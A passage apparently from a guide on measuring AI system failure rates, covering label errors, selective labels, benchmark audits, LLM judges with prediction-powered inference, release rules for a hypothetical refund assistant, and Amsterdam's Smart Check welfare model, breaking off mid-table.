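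The result is least certain about how many failures the agents missed, because that estimate rests on only three missed failures in 300 passed cases. The Wilson interval for 3 in 300 runs from 0.3% to 2.9%, so the agents may have missed between 6 and 55 failures in total. That puts the overall failure rate between 3.7% and 6.1%, before allowing for the sampling of the 2,000. Most additional checking should therefore go to passed cases.

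Teams are more likely to recheck only the failures, because those are the results engineers dispute. If the retailer did this with its 106 failures, it would remove 38 false alarms and report 68 failures, or 3.4%. Each correction would be right, but the reported rate would be below the true one because failures mislabeled as passes would remain uncounted.

Using known failures from the discovery sample to estimate the labellers' sensitivity takes less work, but the estimate will probably be too high because someone has already noticed these failures once.

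The final interval should include the uncertainty about the error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a classifier with a sensitivity of 61 in 70 and a specificity of 91 in 94. It redraws the data and both error rates at random 10,000 times, corrects the result each time, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the corrected results. The method assumes that the error rates are the same for all cases, which is often false. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* cites a study that found labels in chest X-ray datasets were least reliable for the oldest patients. The retailer's agents probably miss more failures among policy exceptions than among routine requests, so the retailer should correct each group's result separately before weighting.

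### Errors that labellers share

Double labelling works well against random errors. If two agents each miss 20% of failures independently, both miss only 4%, and their disagreements reveal most of what each one missed.

Adding more labellers per case doesn't help with mistakes they all make. Suppose the retailer started accepting returns of sale items last spring, but none of the agents labelling the cases noticed. The assistant, which has retrieved last year's policy, wrongly refuses 170 of these returns a month. Every agent passes the refusals, so even ten agents per case would catch at most 680 of the 850 failures, and they would all agree on the other 170. A gap in the rubric has the same effect. If it doesn't mention that a refund for a faulty item includes the original delivery charge, labellers will pass refunds that leave the charge out.

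Such errors can survive a careful process. BIRD is a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can turn questions into database queries, and its creators used double-blind annotation followed by expert review. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found errors in 52.8% of the examples in one part of BIRD. For one question about grades 1 to 12, the annotators had used a column of "K-12" enrolments, which also counts children in kindergarten.

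Three experts independently reviewed each of the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that one of the company's models hadn't solved consistently. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the whole set. In one task, the hidden tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned. One would expect fewer flawed tasks to survive three reviews if reviewers overlooked flaws independently.

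The lawyer's spot check of the agents' labels should reveal some shared errors. The finance team could find others by comparing passed cases with later complaints and disputed card payments. Jin and Zhu used an AI agent to test each answer by running queries on the database, and human experts judged its objections. This review found about 42% more faulty examples than an earlier one by experts alone.

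### Labels from past decisions

The retailer can't avoid labelling by using its records of past fraudulent requests, because agents investigated only the requests they found suspicious. Nobody knows how many of the others were fraudulent. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) called this the selective labels problem.

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives an example from work for a small-loans company. The company learned whether borrowers repaid the loans its officers approved, so it could check an AI system's predictions that those borrowers would default. But if the system recommended a loan that an officer had refused, the company had no repayment record to check.

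Suppose the refund assistant flags 80 past requests as fraud. Agents had investigated 50 of these and confirmed fraud in 30, but nobody had investigated the remaining 30. The precision of the assistant's flags is therefore between 38% (30 of 80) and 75% (60 of 80). If the retailer counted uninvestigated requests as honest, it would report 38% and count the assistant's flag as an error wherever agents had overlooked fraud. If it left them out, it would report 60% (30 of 50), which assumes that uninvestigated requests are as likely to be fraudulent as investigated ones.

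Statisticians often handle missing labels by giving more weight to labelled cases that resemble the unlabelled ones. This can go wrong if agents acted on something the records lack, such as a customer's hesitation on the phone. It also fails for cases that people always decide the same way, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out. If agents never investigate refunds under $20, there are no similar labelled cases to give more weight to.

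Lakkaraju and colleagues partly avoid this problem with a method called contraction, which uses differences in how lenient decision-makers are. In the loan example, the analyst starts with the loans approved by the most lenient officer, whose outcomes are known. The AI system then rejects the loans it rates riskiest until its approval rate matches a stricter officer's, and the analyst compares the share of the remaining loans that defaulted with the share of the stricter officer's loans that did. The comparison is fair only if the officers received similar applications, and the method can't test an AI system that would approve more loans than the most lenient officer.

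A newer method by Ben-Michael and others, which D'Amour explains, uses a trial that randomly gives some decision-makers AI advice. The trial can show exactly how much better or worse people decide with the advice. For an AI system acting alone, as the refund assistant will, it gives only a range, which widens with the share of cases that people refused but the system would have approved.

A simpler remedy for the retailer is to pick 100 uninvestigated requests at random and investigate them. Lenders and courts can't easily do the same, because they would have to grant loans or release defendants at random.

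### Errors in published test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used software to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets, then asked five crowdworkers about each flagged item they checked. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten sets, and about 6% in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

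These were minimum figures, because people checked only what the software had flagged. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators went through all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. Even this figure depends on who checks the labels. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared this relabelling with an earlier one and found that the two agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of images.

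More recent benchmarks aren't cleaner. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very hard questions in many subjects. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) passed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions affected only the worked solution, so not every revised question had a wrong answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from the exam and found 16 with an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer.

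In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. It withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken. The best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks, so by that estimate they passed at least a tenth of all tasks despite those tasks being broken. Some of these probably had tests too weak to reject an incomplete solution.

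| Test set | Checked by | Faulty items | Effect of corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | Volkov and colleagues | About 12% | Accuracy up by at most 1.2 points for models trained on ImageNet labels, and by 5 to 6 for multimodal LLMs |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Zhai and colleagues | 46% revised, 28% uncertain | Scores up by 8 to 12 points; seven models stay in the same order |
| BIRD (part) | Jin and Zhu | 52.8% | On 100 corrected questions, systems move by up to nine places |
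| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | 59.4% of 138 audited tasks | No corrected ranking |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI | About 30% | No corrected ranking |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, partly because some auditors chose examples where they expected problems. Guo found that 11.1% of all ImageNet labels were wrong, but the figure was 61% among images where all 66 of Guo's main classifiers disagreed with the label. The 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified likewise comes from tasks that a strong model kept failing.

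Label errors often leave the ranking of systems unchanged, and the error formula shows why. If the labels have the same sensitivity and specificity for every system, the observed gap between two systems is the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With the strict labellers, true failure rates of 4% and 6% would appear as 5.1% and 6.7%, so the gap would shrink from 2 to 1.6 percentage points but the order would stay the same.

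Correcting labels can change the ranking of systems when some match the wrong labels more often than others. Northcutt and colleagues found that corrections didn't change the order of the models they compared, but larger models reproduced systematic label errors more than smaller ones did. If somewhat more of the test images had been mislabelled, a smaller model would have overtaken a larger one on the corrected labels. On 100 questions from BIRD, corrections moved a system called CHESS from seventh of 16 to first and raised its accuracy from 62% to 81%. The new order is uncertain with so few questions, but it clearly differs a lot from the old leaderboard.

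A stable ranking wouldn't help the retailer much, because the retailer has to compare one assistant's failure rate with a fixed limit. An error of less than one point can change that decision, even though an error of eight points in a score may leave the order of seven models unchanged.

### A second label or a new case

With a budget of 800 labels, the retailer could label 800 requests once or 400 requests twice. Labelling more requests reduces sampling error, while labelling each request twice reduces labelling mistakes. The table combines both sources of error into a typical error for the reported rate, √(bias² + standard error²), when the true rate is 4.25%. The calculation assumes that a senior agent correctly settles any disagreements between two labels, at no extra cost.

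| Labellers | 800 requests, one label each | 400 requests, two labels each |
|---|---|---|
| Catch 80%, wrongly fail 2%, at random | 1.3 points | 1.0 point |
| Catch 80%, wrongly fail 2%, all making the same mistakes | 1.3 points | 1.5 points |
| Catch 95%, wrongly fail 0.2%, at random | 0.7 points | 1.0 point |

Getting second labels for existing cases is more useful than labelling new cases when labellers make many random mistakes, but less useful when they are already accurate. If labellers tend to make the same mistakes, a second label from the same group does not help.

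Bias also makes up more of the error as the sample grows, because a larger sample reduces only the sampling error. The strict labellers overstate the rate by 1.07 points, and this bias exceeds the standard error once the sample passes about 440 cases. The lenient labellers understate the rate by 1.7 points, so their bias exceeds the standard error before the sample reaches 90 cases.

When the goal is instead to pick the better of two classifiers, one label on each of many cases gives the best chance of success, given a large enough budget. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved this in *Don't Label Twice* and found no exception when they numerically checked more than four billion combinations of smaller budgets and error rates. A majority vote makes each label more accurate, but not by enough to make up for having fewer cases. The result can fail if the label errors favour the worse system or if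 collecting the cases is expensive. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reached the same conclusion from real ratings. Rankings were more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings on half as many documents.

Two papers, however, favour collecting more ratings per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) examined seven datasets and found that, with a fixed budget, as many as 100 ratings per item could make a comparison more reproducible. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reached a similar conclusion using data on toxic comments and chatbot safety. The disagreement probably arises because the labels serve different purposes. Measuring how widely people differ about whether a comment is toxic takes more than one rating, but once an agent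 has carefully checked that a refund went to the right card, more ratings would add almost nothing.

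## Using AI models to extend a small set of expert labels

Labelling 400 requests takes one person about 33 hours, while a model judge could label a month's 20,000 requests overnight. Teams are therefore tempted to check the judge once and then use it for all the labelling.

Jane Paik Kim, a researcher at Stanford University, describes this routine in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*. Experts rate a convenient set of cases, and the team measures how well the LLM judge agrees with the experts. If agreement reaches a chosen threshold, the judge takes over and the team discards the expert ratings. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) likewise notes that most evaluation pipelines treat a judge's output as the truth or apply rough fixes.

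### Why good agreement is not enough

A judge that passed every one of the refund assistant's replies unread would still agree with the experts on 95.75% of them.

A judge that does read the replies can mislead almost as badly. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) showed in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge's average can be wrong by as much as its rate of disagreement with the experts, in either direction. Suppose a judge agrees with the experts on 97% of requests. It would report a failure rate of 7.25% if all its errors were false alarms and 1.25% if they were all missed failures. The retailer would hold the assistant back in the first case and release it in the second, even though the judge's agreement with the experts is the same in both.

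Labels from a model can also distort comparisons between systems. Dorner and colleagues used the answers of Llama 3 70B, which gets 79% of MMLU right, as the answer key for ten of the best models of 2024, and their ranking changed a lot. A judge that is less accurate than the systems it grades marks their correct answers as wrong on questions it gets wrong itself.

Agreement also varies between criteria, as it does among human labellers. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which experts and LLMs rated 21 aspects of each conversation. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa that gives credit for near misses, ranged from 0.17 to 0.86.

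### Checking a judge

*AI Evals* recommends a separate judge for each type of failure, except those that ordinary code can check. Code can test two of the retailer's five criteria, so the retailer needs three judges. The first checks whether the decision followed the policy, the second whether the assistant handled a late delivery correctly, and the third whether the assistant escalated legal threats and suspected fraud.

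Each judge needs 100 to 200 expert labels, split into the three sets described earlier (prompt examples, tuning and final test). The tuning and test sets should each contain 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures if possible. A random sample of 100 requests would contain only about four failures of any kind, so the retailer has to search for more failures.

The team then compares the judge's verdicts with the labels in the tuning set and reads the cases where they disagree. Husain and Shankar advise doing some of this by hand before letting software rewrite the prompt, because a disagreement may be caused by a missing document or a wrong expert label. They also advise showing the judge only the parts of the trace it needs. They think the judge can usually be the same model as the assistant, provided its verdicts agree well with human labels.

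The team should report sensitivity and specificity separately. Suppose the test set has 40 failures and 40 good replies, and the judge catches 36 of the failures and passes 39 of the good replies. Its sensitivity is 90%, with a Wilson interval from 77% to 96%, and its specificity is 97.5%, with an interval from 87% to 99.6%. These results show that the judge is useful. But across a month's 19,150 good replies, the specificity interval runs from fewer than 100 false alarms to about 2,500. The retailer therefore can't take the failure rate from the judge alone.

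### Correcting the judge's average

Kim proposes keeping the expert labels and using the judge to stretch them. The judge rates every case, experts rate a random part of them, and the difference between the two on that part corrects the judge's average. Machine-learning researchers call the basic version prediction-powered inference (PPI):

corrected failure rate = judge's rate on all cases + (experts' rate − judge's rate on the cases the experts labelled)

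Suppose a judge rates ten requests and an expert labels a random five of them:

| Request | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge** | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| **Expert** | – | fail | pass | – | pass | – | pass | – | – | pass |

The judge marks three of the ten as failures, or 30%. Of the five that the expert labelled, the judge marks two as failures (40%) and the expert marks one (20%). The judge therefore overstated the failure rate on those five by 20 points, and the corrected rate for all ten is 30% − 20% = 10%. Five labels are far too few for a real audit, and another random five could have given a quite different answer.

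The correction is right on average even if the AI judge is inaccurate, because the experts label a random sample of cases. However, a less accurate judge makes the confidence interval wider.

The same calculation works for a month of requests. Suppose the judge is as accurate as the strict labellers in the previous section, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. It fails 1,063 of the 20,000 requests, or 5.3%. Experts label a simple random sample of 400 and fail 17 (4.25%), while the judge fails 22 of the same 400 (5.5%). The corrected rate is 5.3% + 4.25% − 5.5%, or about 4.1%.

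A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when it is less informative:

corrected failure rate = experts' rate + λ × (judge's rate on all cases − judge's rate on the cases the experts labelled)

If λ (lambda) is 1, this is the first formula, and if λ is 0, the judge has no influence. The best value here is about 0.6, which again gives 4.1%.

The older alternative is the Rogan–Gladen formula, which corrects the judge's rate with its sensitivity and specificity. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that, in large samples, PPI gives a more precise estimate than Rogan–Gladen. Their formulas give these results for the refund judge, with 20,000 machine ratings and 400 expert labels:

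| Method | Standard error | Expert labels needed for the same precision without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 1.01 points | 400 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.04 points | 370 |
| PPI | 0.84 points | 570 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 0.73 points | 770 |

With Rogan–Gladen, the retailer would be slightly better off ignoring the judge. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found the same when they tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. None gave a more precise corrected estimate than the human labels alone would have, though one did on an easier benchmark. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity would need about 96% on both to be worth using at a failure rate of 4.25%.

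Lee and colleagues still prefer Rogan–Gladen because, unlike PPI, it works when the share of failures in the labelled cases differs from the share in the cases being estimated. Suppose the retailer reused labels from the judge's test set, half of which are failures. The experts' failure rate on that set is 50% and the judge's is 41%, so PPI would add nine points to the judge's rate on ordinary requests and give an estimate of 14.3%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 4.25%, provided the judge is as accurate on these hand-picked cases as on ordinary requests, which is doubtful. The retailer can avoid the problem by drawing a fresh random sample for the experts to label and using PPI++.

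Even then, the 95% interval runs from about 2.7% to 5.5%. With 400 expert labels and 20,000 machine ratings, the retailer still can't show that the assistant meets its 5% threshold.

### How many expert labels are still needed

Kim works out in advance how many expert labels a study needs. The calculation depends on R², the share of the variance in the experts' ratings that the judge's ratings explain. If n* is the number of expert labels that would be enough without a judge, and N is the number of cases the judge rates, Kim's formula can be rearranged to give:

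expert labels needed = N × (1 − R²) ÷ (N ÷ n* − R²)

In Kim's main example, a study would need 200 expert labels without machine ratings, and the judge explains 70% of the variance. With 2,000 machine ratings, the study needs 2,000 × 0.3 ÷ (10 − 0.7), or 65 expert labels. More machine ratings help very little, because the study always needs at least n* × (1 − R²) expert labels, which is 60 here.

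| Variance the judge explains | Expert labels needed with 2,000 machine ratings | With unlimited machine ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 182 | 180 |
| 30% | 145 | 140 |
| 50% | 106 | 100 |
| 70% | 65 | 60 |
| 90% | 22 | 20 |

A weak judge therefore saves some expert labelling, and Kim argues that a judge can be used without high agreement. But explaining 70% of the variance is hard when failures are rare. The refund judge agrees with the experts on 97% of requests but explains only 49% of the variance in their labels. To explain 70%, it would have to catch about 90% of failures and wrongly fail only 1% of good replies.

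The retailer needed about 5,000 expert labels to show that an assistant with a true failure rate of 4.25% fails in less than 5% of cases. With this judge and 20,000 machine ratings, it would need about 2,900. At five minutes a case, that would save roughly 175 hours of labelling, but fixing how the assistant handles legal threats and exceptions would save more.

The team has to estimate R² from a pilot. If the estimate is too high, the study will have too few expert labels, so Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low figure. The calculation also assumes that the experts' ratings are correct, so it does not correct for mistakes the experts share.

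### Spending expert time where the judge is weakest

If a judge is reliable on some kinds of case and unreliable on others, experts should label a larger share of the cases where it is unreliable. Kim gives an example with 1,000 cases in two equal groups, where the judge explains 80% of the variance in the first group and 30% in the second. Matching the precision of 200 expert labels takes at least 94 labels, with 33 in the first group and 61 in the second. Labeling 150 cases in the first group and 45 in the second also reaches that precision, but takes 195 labels.

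That contrast makes careful allocation look more valuable than it usually is, because the second plan puts most of the labels where they are least needed. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101 labels by Kim's formula, only seven more than the best plan. In Kim's comparison with equal sampling, careful allocation saves at most 12.9%, when the judge explains 80% of the variance in one group and 10% in the other. With 60% and 30%, it saves barely 2%. A pilot to measure the judge separately in each group could easily use more labels than careful allocation would save.

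Kim's example also assumes that expert ratings vary equally in both groups. In the refund audit they don't, and the groups differ greatly in size. To estimate the overall failure rate as precisely as possible, each group's share of the expert labels should be proportional to

share of production × √(failure rate × (1 − failure rate)) × √(1 − R²)

Suppose the judge explains 60% of the variance on routine requests and 20% on the other two groups. Of 400 expert labels, about 274 should still go to routine requests, 104 to exceptions and 21 to legal threats and suspected fraud. Routine requests get the most labels, even though the judge is best on them, because they are 85% of the traffic. Checking the separate 2% limit on legal threats and suspected fraud still requires its own sample of at least 149 cases.

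### A test in a shopping search

Amazon used a version of PPI before changing the search engine of a shopping app for resellers in India. Many customers type Hindi words in Latin letters, mixed with English, and the search engine handled these queries badly. *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) describes two fixes that used an LLM to rewrite the query. The first translated it into English and corrected mistakes. The second did the same but kept Indian terms such as "kurti" (a kind of tunic), because sellers use them in product names.

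The team had no permanent annotators, so experts spent two hours labelling the search results for 100 queries. An AI model, Claude 3 Sonnet, judged the results for another 8,400. The measure was the share of the top one, two or four results that were relevant. (Divekar and Majumder also tested the method with only 30 labelled queries, but that was on a public dataset, not in the live search.)

The app's team then ran a live experiment. Daily sales were 4.07% higher with the first fix than with the old search and 1.74% higher with the second, and the team adopted the first.

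Divekar and Majumder give two incompatible accounts of whether their method had predicted this. They write that the estimates put the first fix ahead, "which was later confirmed in production deployment". In their list of lessons, they write that the second fix "initially appeared superior in offline analysis". Their published estimates support neither account clearly:

| Relevant results, by the strict definition | First fix | Second fix |
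|---|---|---|
| 100 expert-labelled queries alone, top result | 64.6% | 62.6% |
| 100 expert-labelled queries alone, top four | 65.7% | 63.6% |
| Judge's average probability of relevance, any number of results | 77.4% | 77.6% |
| Combined estimate, top result | 59.5% | 59.7% |
| Combined estimate, top four | 60.3% | 59.4% |

The combined estimates for the two fixes are within a point of each other, and their order changes with the number of results counted and with a looser definition of relevance. The expert labels alone favoured the first fix on every measure, while the AI judge's ratings alone slightly favoured the second. Here, adding 8,400 machine ratings obscured a difference that the experts had correctly identified, though with only 100 queries the experts may have been lucky.

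The method predicted that both fixes would beat the old search by about four or five points under the strict definition, and the live experiment supported that. This is useful evidence that the method can inform a decision to launch, but weak evidence that it can choose between two similar versions.

The test with 30 labelled queries is also hard to interpret because Divekar and Majumder report two different results for it. The standard error was 4.45 points with the expert labels alone. With 60,000 machine-rated queries added, it was 3.50 points in one table and 4.45, no improvement, in another.

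### Limits on what a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues proved that if an AI judge agrees with the experts no more often than the system succeeds, no unbiased method can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half, however many cases the judge rates.

A judge that passes everything agrees with the experts exactly as often as the system succeeds. A real judge that agrees less often than that makes more mistakes than there are failures to find, so its verdicts can't contain much information about the failures.

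The maximum saving in expert labels rises slowly as judges improve. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, it can save at most three-quarters of the labels. Actual savings can fall short of the theoretical maximum. The refund judge makes about two-thirds as many mistakes as the assistant but saves only about half of the labels.

In the experiments by Dorner and colleagues, AI judges reduced the number of expert labels needed by more than half only when the strongest models of 2024 graded a much weaker one. Today's judges are far better, but so are the systems they grade, and the theorem depends on the gap in ability between the two.

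Dorner and colleagues also describe ways around the limit. A judge that reports a probability instead of a plain verdict does slightly better. A judge can reduce the number of expert labels needed by much more when checking an answer is easier than producing it. The retailer can make checking somewhat easier by giving the judge the right policy and the order record, which the assistant had to find.

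*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) extends the theory to comparisons between two versions of the same assistant, where judges may help less or more. Two versions usually succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks, so the judge has little difference to detect. The judge helps mainly if it tends to make the same mistake on both versions' attempts at a task, because those mistakes cancel out.

Adding more AI judges is a poor substitute for experts. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine models, mostly on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Their mistakes overlapped so much that the nine were equivalent to about two independent votes, and the panel did no better than its best member. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected if their errors had been independent.

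Comparing AI judges with each other can still save experts from wasting time on a broken one. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared judges of an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They looked for missing or constant scores and for judges that differed sharply from the rest, and found one that flagged made-up facts where no other judge did. But they had no expert grades, so they couldn't tell which judge was right, and they describe their results as preliminary.

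### When the judge or the assistant changes

Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, points out that AI companies update their models, sometimes without announcing a new version. An update can change the kind of mistakes a judge makes as well as their number. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reran judges on 120 labelled episodes from a test of AI agents. Adding the policy document made no difference to a weaker model's verdicts but made a much stronger model too strict. A retailer that measured its judge as lenient in March could therefore have a harsh one by June if the model was updated in between.

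The remedy is fairly cheap if the retailer has kept its expert labels, because it needs no new labelling. The retailer can run the new judge on the replies the experts labelled and recalculate the correction. Commey recommends keeping a human-reviewed sample for this purpose and recording the exact model and prompt. The retailer should also run the new judge on all 20,000 requests, because the correction only makes sense if the same judge produced both averages.

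Changing the assistant requires more new expert labels, because the old ones describe replies that the new version no longer gives. Reusing the judge's old error rates can make the more accurate model look worse, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but both judges were much worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones than with Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind according to one judge and 22 points behind according to the other, with intervals that excluded a tie. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overstated its lead at 13 to 15 points.

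Fiedler wants reports to state whether the result is corrected, how many expert labels the correction used, whether those labels came from the system under test, and what the interval covers. They should also give the judge's sensitivity and specificity with intervals. If these look poor, the team should make a weaker claim instead of choosing whichever correction gives the best result. For the refund assistant, such a report might read:

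- **Corrected failure rate:** 4.1%, with a 95% interval from 2.7% to 5.5%, which covers the sampling of both the requests and the expert labels.
- **Method:** PPI++, with 20,000 machine ratings and 400 random expert labels, all on replies from the version due for release.
- **Judge's sensitivity:** 82% (14 of 17 failures), with an interval from 59% to 94%.
- **Judge's specificity:** 98% (375 of 383 good replies), with an interval from 96% to 99%.

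## Deciding whether to release, and how Amsterdam decided

The refund assistant's estimated failure rate is 4.25% from the 400 labelled requests, or 4.1% with the model judge's help. Both estimates are under the retailer's 5% limit, but the retailer should compare the limit with the upper end of the interval instead. An assistant with a true failure rate of exactly 5% would produce an estimate below 5% about half the time.

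### The release rule

| 95% interval | What it means | Usual decision |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely below the limit | The failure rate is very probably acceptable | Release, if severe failures and subgroups also pass |
| Contains the limit | The evidence doesn't settle the question | Gather more data, or restrict the release |
| Entirely above the limit | The failure rate is very probably too high | Stop and repair |

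The interval from the 400 requests runs from 2.1% to 6.4%, so the audit hasn't shown a rate below 5%. The upper end of a 95% interval is slightly stricter than the one-sided 5% test the retailer used to plan its sample size, but the one-sided bound is also too high, at 6.0% (4.25% + 1.645 × 1.09). Using the judge as well lowers the upper end of the interval to 5.5%, still above 5%. The retailer should choose one of these bounds before labelling, because eventually a result will pass by one and fail by the other.

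Severe failures need the same comparison with their own limit. For legal threats and suspected fraud, the interval runs from 12.7% to 30.0%, far above the 2% limit. More labels won't bring it below the limit, and a good overall rate can't make up for it.

The retailer should then check subgroups, including groups of customers as well as types of request. Suppose it labels 100 Spanish requests and seven fail. The Wilson interval is 3.4% to 13.7%, so the true failure rate for Spanish requests could be below average or nearly three times the limit. A finding of "no significant difference" would be accurate, but it would mostly reflect the small sample. Until it has more labels, the retailer could send Spanish requests to human agents.

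That would be a restricted release. A company can also restrict a feature by type of request, by the amount of money involved, or by having a person approve each decision. If agents approve each decision, the retailer would have to measure how often the agent and the assistant fail together, because agents who see a suggested answer tend to follow it.

### Applying the rule to the refund assistant

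The retailer shouldn't release this version. The legal and fraud cases settle that on their own.

Launching for routine requests only, where the assistant failed 3% of the time, would require a new filter and a larger sample. The assistant often failed to pass legal threats to an agent as it was supposed to, so the retailer would need a separate filter to keep such requests away from it, and would have to test that filter too. The limit would also have to drop to 4%, the agents' own failure rate on routine requests. The interval for the assistant's failure rate on these requests is 1.4% to 6.4%, which extends above that limit. If the true rate is 3%, showing that it is below 4% would take about 2,200 cases.

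Repairing the assistant looks better. After the repairs considered earlier, the retailer would need to test it on about 830 new random requests for the overall limit, and on at least 149 legal and fraud cases, with no failures, for the separate limit on those cases. An assistant that fails on 2% of such cases would rarely pass all 149, so the engineers should aim for a failure rate well below 2%.

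Labelling these 979 cases once would take about 82 hours and cost roughly $2,900 at the agents' rate. Each month's delay would cost the retailer much more, $36,600 in staff savings it had hoped to make, and the pressure to launch on an unclear result will come from that loss.

### What the audit report must state

A stranger should be able to repeat the calculation and see who made each choice. For the refund assistant, the report would need at least the following.

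| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| System | The exact model, prompts, policy documents and tools, and the date the team froze them |
| People | Who wrote the criteria, signed the limits, labelled the cases and could stop the launch, and what stake each had in the result |
| Criteria | The full rubric, the limits of 5% and 2%, and the reasons for them |
| Population | 63,100 tickets from three months, less 2,900 duplicates and 200 cases already used, leaving 60,000 requests |
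| Sample | 200 routine requests, 120 exceptions and 80 legal or fraud cases; the program and seed; any unusable cases |
| Labels | What labellers could see, how often they agreed, who settled disputes, and what a recheck of passed cases found |
| Counts | 6, 12 and 16 failures in the three groups |
| Result | 4.25%, with an interval from 2.1% to 6.4%, the formula behind it and each group's share of production |
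| Earlier attempts | Every previous confirmation sample and its result |
| Decision | Who decided, on what grounds, and who objected |
| Expiry | Which changes to the model, the policy or the mix of requests would call for a new test |

Anyone can recompute the 4.25% from the counts and the shares. Earlier attempts are easier to leave out, and readers can't reconstruct them. If a team tests five versions that are all exactly at the limit, there is a 23% chance that at least one passes a one-sided 5% test by luck, and a reader who sees only the successful test can't know how many were run.

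### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam took many of these steps with a welfare model called Smart Check, and it let outsiders examine the results. The fullest account is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the journalists its code and documentation, but privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, also by Lighthouse Reports, explains that the journalists instead wrote tests for city officials, who ran them on the real data and sent back totals.

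This arrangement depends on trusting the city. The city couldn't reproduce its own split between training and test data, and some of the new figures differed from those in its bias report, but Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had adjusted the numbers.

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check welfare applications and refer suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. Smart Check was meant to take over the first screening. It used 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, to calculate a risk score, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

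Amsterdam wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them justified, no bias against vulnerable groups, and better results than caseworkers achieved. People who receive too much social assistance have to pay it back, and Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the city mainly hoped to keep them out of debt.

These aims are much better than "catch fraud" because each describes an outcome that might not happen. But the published accounts give no numerical limits for them. "No bias" needs a limit because two groups will almost never have exactly equal rates in a sample.

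The Participation Council, a committee of 15 that included welfare recipients and their advocates, objected to the project's aims. It persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to drop age, but in March 2022 it still asked the city to abandon the project. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review feature republished by the Pulitzer Center, quotes the council's letter, which said that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everybody was "disproportionate". Testing the model's accuracy can't resolve this objection, which is about whether the city should score applicants at all.

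### The labels and the training sample

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the case had been "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation, and it records a judgement about whether someone deserved a closer look rather than a finding of fraud. If caseworkers had been more likely to see a problem in a foreign applicant's papers, the model would learn the same tendency and score well for matching their labels.

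The sample had the selective labels problem too, because it contained only people someone had chosen to investigate. More than 50% of the training cases were investigation-worthy, while the old process flagged about 7% of the people it covered. A model trained on such a sample will tend to score ordinary applicants too high.

### The first test and four measures of fairness

Before using the model on anyone, the city ran it on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022, which the model hadn't seen. Staff re-investigated the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants, so the test was close to a silent trial.

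The results depended on the measure of fairness. In the table, a "sound" application is one that didn't merit investigation.

| Measure | Meaning | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
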